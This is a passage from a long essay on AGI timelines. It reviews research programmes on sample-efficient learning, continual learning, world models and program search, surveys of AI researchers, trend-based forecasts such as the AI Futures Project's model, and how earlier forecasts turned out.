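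Many forecasts leave out the possibility of a major pause. 80,000 Hours, for example, gives its probabilities assuming there won't be one. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 60 per cent chance of arriving by 2035 if there is no pause, and a 25 per cent chance of being delayed beyond 2035 by an agreement. The overall chance of AGI by 2035 is then 0.75 × 60 per cent, or 45 per cent, with no change in the forecaster's view of the technology.

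## Human learning and the research programmes that seek new foundations

Shortages of chips and data would matter less if models learned more from each example. Children show that this is possible, since they learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that developers use to train a language model. Some researchers conclude that current methods lack something basic, and a few have left the large AI companies to look for it.

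### A child's words and a model's tokens

Children hear roughly 100,000 to a million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by their third birthday, according to Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, put the total by age 13 below 100 million, while *Once Upon a Time* (2025) puts it between 100 million and a billion, although both draw on the same 2017 study. Llama-3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11.5 trillion words. That is over 10,000 times what a 13-year-old has heard on the highest estimate, and over 100,000 times on the lowest.

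In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, researchers train language models on no more than 100 million words. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words from the text on either side. It scored 86.1 per cent on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical near-copy. That is within 2.5 points of the human score. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports 80.5 per cent for an ordinary model with 410 million parameters, trained on about 230 billion words. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the BabyLM organisers removed test sentences with rare words, but ordinary refinements seem to have closed most of the gap with people in grammar.

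They have not done the same for knowledge of the world. Hu and colleagues also gave the models pairs of statements that test common sense and physical facts, where guessing scores 50 per cent. Most entries did little better than that, and the best, GPT-BERT, scored 58.4 per cent. The training text may not contain the facts. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on transcripts of videos from individual children's early years. These too improved acceptably on grammar but less on meaning and world knowledge.

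In 2024, entrants improved their results with new training objectives, new architectures and better text. Those who ordered the text from easy to hard gained nothing on average, and those who built in linguistic assumptions scored lower, as one would expect from Sutton's bitter lesson.

Frank found that children also get better at learning as they go. He fitted a model to parents' records of the words that 1,841 children said. In this model, a child's odds of saying a given word grow in proportion to

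t^κ,

where t is age. If κ is 1, every hour of speech counts the same. Frank's estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and at 10.6, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,550. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler can pick up "ibex" from a handful of mentions at the zoo. Small language models that Frank trained on speech to children had a κ of about 1. Some of the children's acceleration may come from maturing brains or better pronunciation, since parents can only report the words a child manages to say.

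### Evolution, the senses and learning within a session

A child starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a model starts from random numbers, so one objection to the comparison is that pretraining has to do the work of both evolution and childhood. But the human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, or some 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. Ten trillion words take up tens of terabytes. Evolution could have supplied useful biases and a good way of learning, but it cannot have passed on anything like that much knowledge. In his November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever made the related point that people learn mathematics and programming well, though evolution had no chance to prepare them for either.

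Children also see, touch and move, and adults answer them, so *Reading Without a Reader* treats the comparison as a rough illustration. BabyLM entries trained on pictures and text did not beat the organisers' baselines, though adding images ought to help if the senses explain the gap. Models that learned from a larger model's feedback did not beat the best text-only ones either, as Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. But few teams tried either method, and captioned photographs convey little of what a child experiences. Hu and colleagues point out that blind children learn language largely without difficulty, so sight at least isn't essential.

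The best objection is that a trained model can learn quickly from a prompt. A frontier model given a one-sentence explanation of an invented word can use the word correctly straight away, much as an adult would. This ability seems to require training on more words than any child hears. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it did not emerge reliably in models trained on 100 million words, and cites evidence that the circuits behind it form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. But a company needs to train a model on that text only once and can then copy it for every customer.

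So inefficient pretraining may be tolerable. Inefficiency matters more when data is scarce, as with one client's tastes or one office's habits. Whatever the model learns from a prompt is lost when the session ends.

### Continual learning

Dwarkesh Patel thinks this forgetting keeps AI out of most jobs. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he describes spending over a hundred hours on language-model tools for his podcast, for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated the results five out of ten. His human editors became extremely good by noticing small things over time, whereas a model improved during a session but lost that improvement when the session ended. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. He thought that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025,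 less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

Developers could in principle keep adjusting a model's parameters as it works, but training on a stream of new examples tends to overwrite old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Serving thousands of customers from one set of parameters is also cheaper than maintaining a set for each, and every update might need fresh safety tests. In a reader discussion at the blog Astral Codex Ten, one commenter attributes the absence of continual learning more to these costs than to any technical limit. Another summarises the opposing argument, that reinforcement learning cannot turn a model trained by imitation into a continual learner because developers would have to train it to learn continually from the start.

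Long contexts might work instead. If an employee reads, hears and writes 50,000 words each working day, six months of work comes to about 8 million tokens, only four times a context of 2 million. An agent that spent a million tokens a day on its own reasoning would accumulate about 125 million in the same period. The computation for attention in a standard transformer grows with the square of the context length. Going from 2 million tokens to a billion would multiply it by 250,000, which Patel considered implausible without a new architecture, according to TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025).

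Agents can also keep notes or compress their history. Patel has seen compression fail in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which undid an improvement because its summary had left out the reason for it. Compression has since helped GPT-6 Astra reach a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with the model's parameters frozen, although the benchmark's games are short compared with a job.

Frequent retraining is the third substitute. A developer can gather lessons from millions of sessions and train them into the next model, which starts every job with experience no single employee could have. This works well for lessons that many customers share, but less well for one client's preferences, which may be confidential and which no other customer needs.

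AI developers pay suppliers to build environments in which models practise using Excel or a web browser. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. This is too simple, because employers prefer to hire people who already know Excel, even though new staff could learn it, and developers can teach a model a skill once and then copy it for free. Zvi Mowshowitz also finds, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, that once he has worked out how to get AI to do something, he doesn't have to work it out again.

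Patel himself expects continual learning to arrive in stages, as learning from prompts did, with early versions that only partly work. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay from that month allows another five to ten years for it to reach human level. If the stages consist of better notes, cheaper long contexts and faster retraining, continual learning will be a refinement of current methods.

### LeCun's world models

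LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start AMI Labs, and in July 2026 he was still calling language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He argues that intelligence needs a world model, an internal model of how the world responds to actions, and that predicting raw data is a bad way to get one. A program that predicts every pixel of a video has to guess where each blade of grass will be, which is impossible and useless.

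His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder network turns video into lists of numbers, called representations. During training the software hides part of a clip, and a predictor network guesses the representation of the hidden part from that of the visible part. In simplified form the loss is

| P(E(x)) − Ē(y) |,

where x is the visible video, y the hidden part, E the encoder, P the predictor, and Ē a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. A language model's target is fixed, because the next token is whatever the writer wrote. A JEPA also learns its targets, so it can drop details that nobody could predict. The danger is collapse. If the encoder gave every clip the same numbers, every prediction would be perfect and worthless. The slow copy helps to prevent this.

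In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta trained an encoder on over a million hours of internet video. They froze it and trained a separate predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video to estimate how an action would change the next frame's representation. To move an object, the software tests sequences of actions in the predictor and looks for the one that ends closest to a picture of the goal. Robot arms picked up and placed unfamiliar objects this way in two laboratories where the researchers had collected no data, but the researchers supplied intermediate goals. Planning took about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes for a method that generates pixels, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026).

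In May 2026 LeCun and two co-authors proved that one version, LeJEPA, can recover the true state of a scene, such as an object's position and speed, up to a rotation of the coordinates. The proof assumes that the hidden quantities follow a bell curve and that the data cover the possibilities evenly, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026). When a simulated robot arm moved evenly through its range, the model recovered the joint angles with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When the data came from an arm pursuing a goal, R² never exceeded 0.5. This is a problem for a theory of agents, because agents pursue goals. A second preprint from the same month found that current models are brittle.

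Work on control has continued with *LeWAM* (2026), which trains a single JEPA that can either act directly or plan by evaluating possible actions. But *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the performance of earlier planners "promising yet still limited". None of these systems plans anything like a month of office work. AMI Labs was still in a "research and building phase" in September, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

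The current approach looks more likely to absorb JEPA than to be replaced by it. V-JEPA 2's encoder and its robot predictor are both transformers, and Assran and colleagues improved the encoder by scaling up the model, the data and the length of training. They also connected it to a language model to answer questions about videos. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes a system that plugs frozen JEPA features into existing robot models built around language. The fifteenfold reduction in planning time is a refinement, because more compute would give the same speed. JEPA would be a new foundation if it made possible a kind of long-range planning that token and pixel predictors could not achieve with any amount of compute.

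### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Rich Sutton set out their programme in the 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They argue that imitating people can't take AI far beyond what people know. They propose that agents learn instead from their own long streams of experience, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world, such as a student's exam results, rather than on a person's opinion of the agent's plan. Sutton objects that a language model predicts what a person would say, not what will happen, so it gets no signal that it was wrong.

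The classic mechanism is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s and which neuroscientists later found to match the brain's dopamine signals. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the total it expects from each situation s, and after every step it updates

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + V(s′) − V(s)],

where r is what the step brought, s′ is the new situation and α is the step size. Suppose a driver expects to get home in 30 minutes. Ten minutes later she meets a traffic jam and expects 35 more, which makes 45. With α at 0.1, she raises her estimate for the whole trip to 31.5 at once, before she gets home. RL on checkable problems, in its basic form, waits for the final answer.

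The programme's great successes are in games. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go from the rules alone and beat the best programs. Sutton, Shibhansh Dohare and others also reported in 2024 that an ordinary network trained on a long series of tasks gradually loses its ability to learn, until it does no better on new tasks than a simple linear model. Resetting a few of the least-used units now and then prevented the decline. This decline would be serious for a system that never stops learning, but the remedy is a small change to the usual training algorithm.

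Learning from experience does not by itself make a learner efficient. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, as the news site Transformer notes in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, whereas Florida asks a learner for 50 hours of practice, perhaps 2,000 miles. (The cars could drive well long before 200 million miles, and a teenager has already spent years moving around the world.)

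AI companies have already adopted part of this programme. They use reinforcement learning to train agents in simulated offices and shops, but they start from a model pretrained on internet text. Sutton would start without the text. That choice would be justified only if, on tasks other than games, an agent that started without text outperformed a language-model agent with the same compute and the same experience.

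### Searching for programs

Chollet argues that deep learning is good at judging resemblance but bad at exact rules that have to work the same way every time. He wants a system to write a short program for each new problem, test it on the examples, and reuse the useful pieces later. The obstacle is the number of possible programs, since 100 possible operations allow 10²⁰ programs of ten steps. If a neural network can narrow each step to three likely operations, about 59,000 programs remain, and a computer can try them all. Such systems are called neurosymbolic because a learned network guides a search over explicit symbols.

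*Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) claims that token prediction can't lead to AGI by itself, but offers no experiment to show this. It presents neurosymbolic methods as part of a way past token prediction. One result it cites suggests that language models and symbolic methods are merging. GPT-4's success rate on a number puzzle rose from 4 to 74 per cent when researchers had it explore and evaluate several lines of reasoning, with no change to the model itself. Today's agents go further and write their own code, as Astra did when it built search programs for the ARC-AGI-3 games, and the proofs in Lean combine a learned model with a symbolic checker. Chollet may well be right that exact programs are necessary. If so, language models that write programs already do much of what he proposes.

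Very small networks posed a different challenge. In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters. It keeps a draft answer and a scratchpad of numbers, and repeatedly runs the same two-layer network to revise them, updating the scratchpad several times before each change to the answer. She reported that it scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, better than many language models of the day, with less than a ten-thousandth of their parameters.

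This is good evidence that repeated computation can replace size on some problems, but weak evidence about general intelligence, because she trained the network only for this family of puzzles, using many altered copies of them, and it can't process language. The ARC Prize organisers examined an earlier model of the same type and found that its brain-inspired two-level structure added little and that most of the benefit came from repeated revision. Large models can also use repeated revision, and those that reason at length have since scored far higher on both sets of puzzles.

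### Sutskever and Byrnes

Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and has the better career. He thinks models resemble the first student. He said he had ideas about the cause but could not discuss them, so outsiders can't tell whether the remedy would be a refinement of current methods. His "age of research" still includes "big computers", so he does not expect compute to stop mattering.

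Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies brain-like AI, made the most radical case in "Foom & Doom", a 2025 series of posts. Human brains have hardly changed in 100,000 years, yet people have since invented farming, science and spaceflight with no one to copy. Byrnes infers from this that the brain runs a powerful general learning algorithm. He thinks the algorithm is fairly simple, because the cortex looks much the same whether it handles sight or speech. He also thinks language models lack this algorithm and get their abilities from the text people wrote. He expects superhuman AI to follow quickly once someone finds the algorithm, and to need far less compute than today's models.

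The small genome supports part of this, because it limits how complicated the algorithm can be. But 750 megabytes leaves room for far more design than the few hundred lines of the present recipe, and even a short program can be very hard to find. The invention of science also took many people thousands of years, with writing and trade to help them, so it is unclear how much of it to credit to the algorithm in an individual brain. The proofs of 2026 count against the idea that language models can only rework what people have written, although those models started from human mathematics.

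Of these programmes, Byrnes's would most clearly replace the present recipe. It is also the hardest to test, because nobody has found the algorithm yet.

### Results that would show a need for new foundations

To show that new foundations are needed, researchers have to find that current methods level off as compute increases while an alternative keeps improving. Beating today's models is not enough, because current methods might achieve the same result with more compute.

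| Programme | Result that would show it is needed |
|---|---|
| Continual learning | Over six months in a job, agents with notes, long contexts and regular retraining stop improving, while people and a system that updates its own parameters do not |
| JEPA world models | Given the same video and compute, JEPA systems learn to plan long physical tasks, and token or pixel predictors still fail as budgets grow |
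| Learning from experience | An agent that learns without human text overtakes language-model agents at real work |
| Program synthesis | A program searcher solves new kinds of problem on which language models that write code make no progress with scale |
| Small recursive models | One small network, trained broadly, matches large models on tasks that neither has practised |
| Sutskever's better generalisation | A model masters a new skill with as little practice as a person, and larger standard models get no closer to doing so |
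| Byrnes's brain-like algorithm | A system with a child's experience and modest compute learns to talk and goes on to do original science |

None of the published results meets these conditions, but small experiments could easily miss a good idea. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was modest on small budgets and grew with compute, and a new foundation might also show only a modest advantage at first. The challengers have much less money to test their ideas at scale. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. That is about a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

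## Surveys and quantitative forecasts

No experiment has yet shown whether AGI needs new foundations, so forecasters have to rely partly on judgement. Several organisations have surveyed hundreds of researchers, and a few groups have built models that forecast dates from measured trends.

### What researchers expect

Sceptics of scaling often cite a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). A panel of 24 experienced researchers worked on the report and surveyed the field, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). Of 475 respondents, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. About two thirds of the sample were academics and a fifth worked for companies, as van der Weij noted on LessWrong. The question covered every current approach, although The Decoder's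 *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presented the result as doubt about language models.

The respondents answered before GPT-5, Claude Mythos Preview and the mathematical proofs of 2026, when reinforcement learning on checkable problems had only just taken off. They also gave no dates, so a respondent who thought scaling alone would not suffice could have expected the missing idea within a year or not for a century.

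A small survey from October 2026 suggests that many researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had worked on AI papers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Just over 52 per cent thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, yet 66 per cent thought it already existed or would arrive within five years. The shares add up to more than 118 per cent, so at least 18 per cent of the sample gave both answers. With so few respondents, each share could easily be off by ten points.

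The research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers on AI timelines since 2016. It published its latest round in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and the analysis used 1,580 answers. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

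| Survey | Even chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even chance that machines could do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the questions hardly changed between rounds, so each column can be compared from year to year. The columns are less comparable with each other, because only the question about tasks tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the question about occupations comes after questions on particular jobs. AI Impacts doesn't know how much of the 56-year gap comes from such details.

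Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. To turn these answers into one date, analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. For the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) averaged the probabilities. If one researcher gives AGI a 90 per cent chance by 2035 and another gives it 10 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, which neither of them believes.

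Researchers' forecasts have sometimes moved later. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed 170 people, whose median date for an even chance was 2040, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). That is two years earlier than the AI Impacts result of 2024, though their sample included a group of AGI researchers, who one would expect to be optimistic. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when surveyors questioned some of the 2016 respondents again three years later, their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

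The most recent large panel gave a much later date. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, AGI had to beat the top tenth of professionals at 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The experts' median was 2050. According to the institute's June summary, that date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the panel gave an 80 per cent chance. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5).

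These experts could take Claude Mythos Preview into account, but not GPT-6 Astra or the proofs that followed. Their strict definition also partly explains why their answers differ from the Cybernews answers.

People inside AI companies expect much faster progress than outsiders do. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91 per cent of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. Over half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their present work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. Staff see unreleased models and use the best tools. But people who expect fast progress are more likely to join such a company, and once they join they have a financial interest in that progress.

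### How the AI Futures Project turns trends into dates

The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, begins its forecast with a milestone called the "automated coder". Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Human engineers may still be useful at that point.

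The AI Futures Project's mid-2026 update explains that the original model used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute that an automated coder would require. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this differs from extending a line on METR's chart. Suppose effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the horizon doubles every four months, and an automated coder needs ten more doublings. With three doublings a year, each requires 12^(1/3), or about 2.3, times as much effective compute as the last, so ten require about 4,000 times as much.

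| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to an automated coder |
|---|---|
| 12-fold, as now | 3.3 years |
| 4.5-fold, after a chip shortage | 5.5 years |
| 36-fold, if AI doubles the pace of better methods | 2.3 years |

A line on METR's chart gives only the 3.3 years, while a model based on effective compute can also include slower chip production and AI's help with research.

To include that help, the forecaster has to convert faster coding into faster research. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) used a standard formula from economics, which it says resembles the AI Futures Project's assumption about labour and compute:

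Y = q_n^β × q_o^(1−β),

where Y is research output, q_n is the amount of code, q_o is the amount of everything else, and β is the share of researchers' time that goes on coding. If the amount of code rises M-fold and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of M^β. With β at one half, eight times as much code gives 2.8 times the research, and 20 times as much gives 4.5 times.

That is much more than the 1.9-fold speedup that 20-fold faster coding would give if every project needed a fixed mix of coding and other work. In that case, research could never go more than twice as fast, however good the coding agents became. The formula instead assumes that researchers can use more code to make up for scarce judgement, for instance by testing ten ideas when they cannot tell which is best. Dates from such models therefore depend heavily on how far researchers can substitute code for judgement,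 and the supply of chips limits how many ideas they can test.

After the automated coder, the model covers the automation of "research taste" (judging which experiments are worth running) and then a possible intelligence explosion.

The mid-2026 update also uses measured coding speed-ups and revenue. In 80,000 Hours' simple version of the revenue argument, systems that earned $10 trillion a year would probably be close to AGI. From today's $100 billion, revenue would reach that level in 4.2 years if it tripled every year, or in 2.7 years at the 5.5-fold rate of 2026. The $10 trillion is an order-of-magnitude guess, but a tenfold error would move the date by only about two years if revenue tripled annually. A more serious problem is that companies could automate all the work that is easy to check, and revenue would then stop growing while AI was still well short of AGI.

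The resulting dates have moved in both directions. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was late 2029; three months later, it was mid-2028. The project's mid-2026 update moved its dates slightly earlier again. Another update followed METR's autumn report on Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat below one half. He presents this as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project, suggesting that the project's estimate is now higher. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who introduced the term "prosaic AGI" in 2016, expects very rapid progress very soon.

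### The forecasts side by side

Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours guide, gives 40 per cent to a fast scenario, in which AI has transformative effects within the next few years. He gives 30 per cent to a medium scenario, in which progress slows around 2029 but AI still has those effects before 2036. The remaining 30 per cent includes a long scenario in which AI stays bad at ill-defined work. He says these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

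In late July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus listed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Such forecasts estimate when AI will meet a list of capability thresholds, and some lists include robotics. Sarma and colleagues report that these forecasts fell from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and has worked with the AI Futures Project, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. In his post *My AI Opinions*, he gives even odds that AI will be doing half of those jobs in practice less than ten years after AGI arrives.

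80,000 Hours considers Ege Erdil's *The case for multidecade AI timelines* probably the most influential argument for longer timelines. Erdil, one of the researchers who corrected Chinchilla's scaling constants, expects AI to transform society over roughly thirty years. People who expect longer timelines argue that inventions come from learning by doing throughout the economy, and that AI needs years of real-world data to learn many important tasks. If so, automated researchers in a laboratory could not speed up progress much on their own.

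| Forecast | Date | What arrives | Condition | Driving assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 50% by 2042 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | Science continues without major disruption | Researchers' own judgement |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Median 2050 | AGI on its strict definition | AGI arrives before 2100 | Panellists' own judgement |
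| Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | "First general AI system" | None stated | Forecasters' own judgement |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Median mid-2028 | Automated coder | None stated | Time horizons keep rising with effective compute |
| Todd, October 2026 | 40% in the next few years, 70% before 2036 | AI with transformative effects | No major pause | Inputs grow fast until about 2028, then slow |
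| Alexander | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | None stated | Abilities that are hard to measure improve as fast as time horizons |
| Erdil, 2025 | About three decades | AGI | None stated | Progress needs wide deployment as well as research |

The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI Futures Project expects AI that beats experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years after the automated coder. Adding that gap to Kokotajlo's April forecast gives a date between mid-2029 and mid-2031, not far from the Metaculus date.

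The methods behind the shift towards earlier dates are not very independent. Kokotajlo, Todd and Alexander all rely on METR's time horizons, and Todd also cites the AI Futures Project. This weakens Sarma and colleagues' argument that the shift means more because independent methods show it. If METR's tasks overstate what agents can do in real work, as the figures from OpenAI and Google suggest, all three forecasts will be too early for the same reason.

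### The wait for a new paradigm

Suppose that AGI does need an advance as large as the transformer. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that this would not put AGI safely far away. He uses Lindy's Law, the rule that something which has lasted for a years should be expected to last about a years more. In its exact form,

P(no new paradigm within t years) = a/(a + t).

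The formula follows if today is a random moment in the gap between two paradigms. Let f be the fraction of the gap that has already passed, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The whole gap is a/f years, so the remaining wait is a/f − a. The wait exceeds t years when f is less than a/(a + t), which has probability a/(a + t).

The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait is nine years. Setting a/(a + t) to 3/4 gives a one-in-four chance that the wait ends within three years. Alexander does the same calculation for deep learning, which he dates to 2010. The calculation could also start from other events on his list of landmarks.

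| Last comparable advance | Age in 2026 | Median wait | One-in-four chance within | Chance of another by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time reasoning, 2024 | 2 years | 2 years | 8 months | 82% |
| Chatbots trained on human ratings, 2022 | 4 years | 4 years | 16 months | 69% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 9 years | 3 years | 50% |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 16 years | 5 years | 36% |
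| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 years | 59 years | 20 years | 13% |

The answer for 2035 therefore ranges from 13 to 82 per cent, depending on how large an advance one thinks AGI needs. The first two rows are refinements of present methods, so they are the wrong comparison for someone who thinks those methods are inadequate. For LeCun's view, the transformer row is the natural one to start with.

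The rule would have done poorly but not absurdly in the past. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer network, it would have given a median wait of nine years for the next paradigm and a 21 per cent chance of a wait of at least 34 years, which is how long deep learning took to arrive. In 2015, five years into deep learning, it would have given a 29 per cent chance of a new paradigm within two years, and the transformer arrived in 2017. The rule spreads its probabilities so widely that it is hard to refute with a few cases.

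The rule's main assumption is doubtful because people ask about new paradigms during AI booms, not at random moments. The rule also implies that the chance of a breakthrough falls as the wait goes on, from 10 per cent in the first year to about 5 per cent in the tenth. Alexander argues that growing numbers of researchers keep the time between advances roughly constant, which would not produce this decline. He expects AI researchers to speed up progress further, so he treats the rule as an upper limit on the wait.

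An alternative is to assume that large advances come at a constant average rate. If that rate is one every ten years, as 80,000 Hours estimates, the chance of at least one within three years is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26 per cent, and the chance within nine years is 59 per cent. These figures are close to Alexander's. But if we count only the two gaps from 1967 to 2010 and from 2010 to 2017, the average gap is 25 years, and the chances drop to 11 and 30 per cent.

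A new paradigm would also take time to develop after its discovery. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander thinks most of that time went on scaling up, and that a laboratory could now give a new method huge amounts of compute immediately. If development still took five years, the discovery would have to come by the end of 2030 to matter by 2035, which has a 31 per cent chance under the rule. If only half of the advances of this size would supply what is missing for AGI, the chance drops to about 15 per cent.

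Alexander also argues, independently of the formula, that companies will not bother with new paradigms while language models still improve with scale. If scaling stalls, he expects them to spend a few confused months trying existing proposals, after which progress will resume from where it stopped. The switch to reinforcement learning in 2024 fits this account, but that was a refinement that worked with existing models. A replacement for those models might need years of work to match them, and no current candidate has yet been shown to keep improving where they level off.

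### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of test scores have often been too low. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to need until 2030 to reach 97 per cent on FrontierMath, which models saturated in 2026. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a history of the coming five years, "What 2026 Looks Like", which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* considers remarkably accurate. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He was wrong in the other direction about AI-generated propaganda, which did not increase as he had expected. (Alexander was helping Kokotajlo with *AI 2027* when he wrote this assessment.)

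Forecasts about jobs and general ability have more often been too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, had graded five by September 2026. The prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The other four failed: Geoffrey Hinton's about radiologists, Amodei's that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The website probably makes forecasters look worse than they are because it picks the most attention-grabbing claims. Altman may also have been wrong by only a few months, since 80,000 Hours reports that many software engineers found coding agents extremely useful by early 2026.

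In *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo's group published in April 2025, coding agents substantially speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The updated model of December 2025 put superintelligence in 2034. In The Independent's article on the update, *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*, Kokotajlo said that things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario, and that his own dates had been later than 2027 even when he published it.

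Less than a year later, METR concluded that research done by AI had probably caused most of Anthropic's roughly twofold acceleration. Zvi considers this several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's interval runs from about 1.3 to 3, so Greenblatt's forecast may have been only slightly too low. If Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, as Naam suspects, the comparison with *AI 2027* also makes the scenario look better than it should.

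These results cover at most five years, and most of them concern things people can count or test. No forecaster has a record of predicting AGI, and some current predictions will be hard to grade. The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes each autumn, grades its own predictions and found that two of last year's ten came true, five partly came true and three failed. As Lee points out, its new list ends with "AGI 2027" but does not define AGI.
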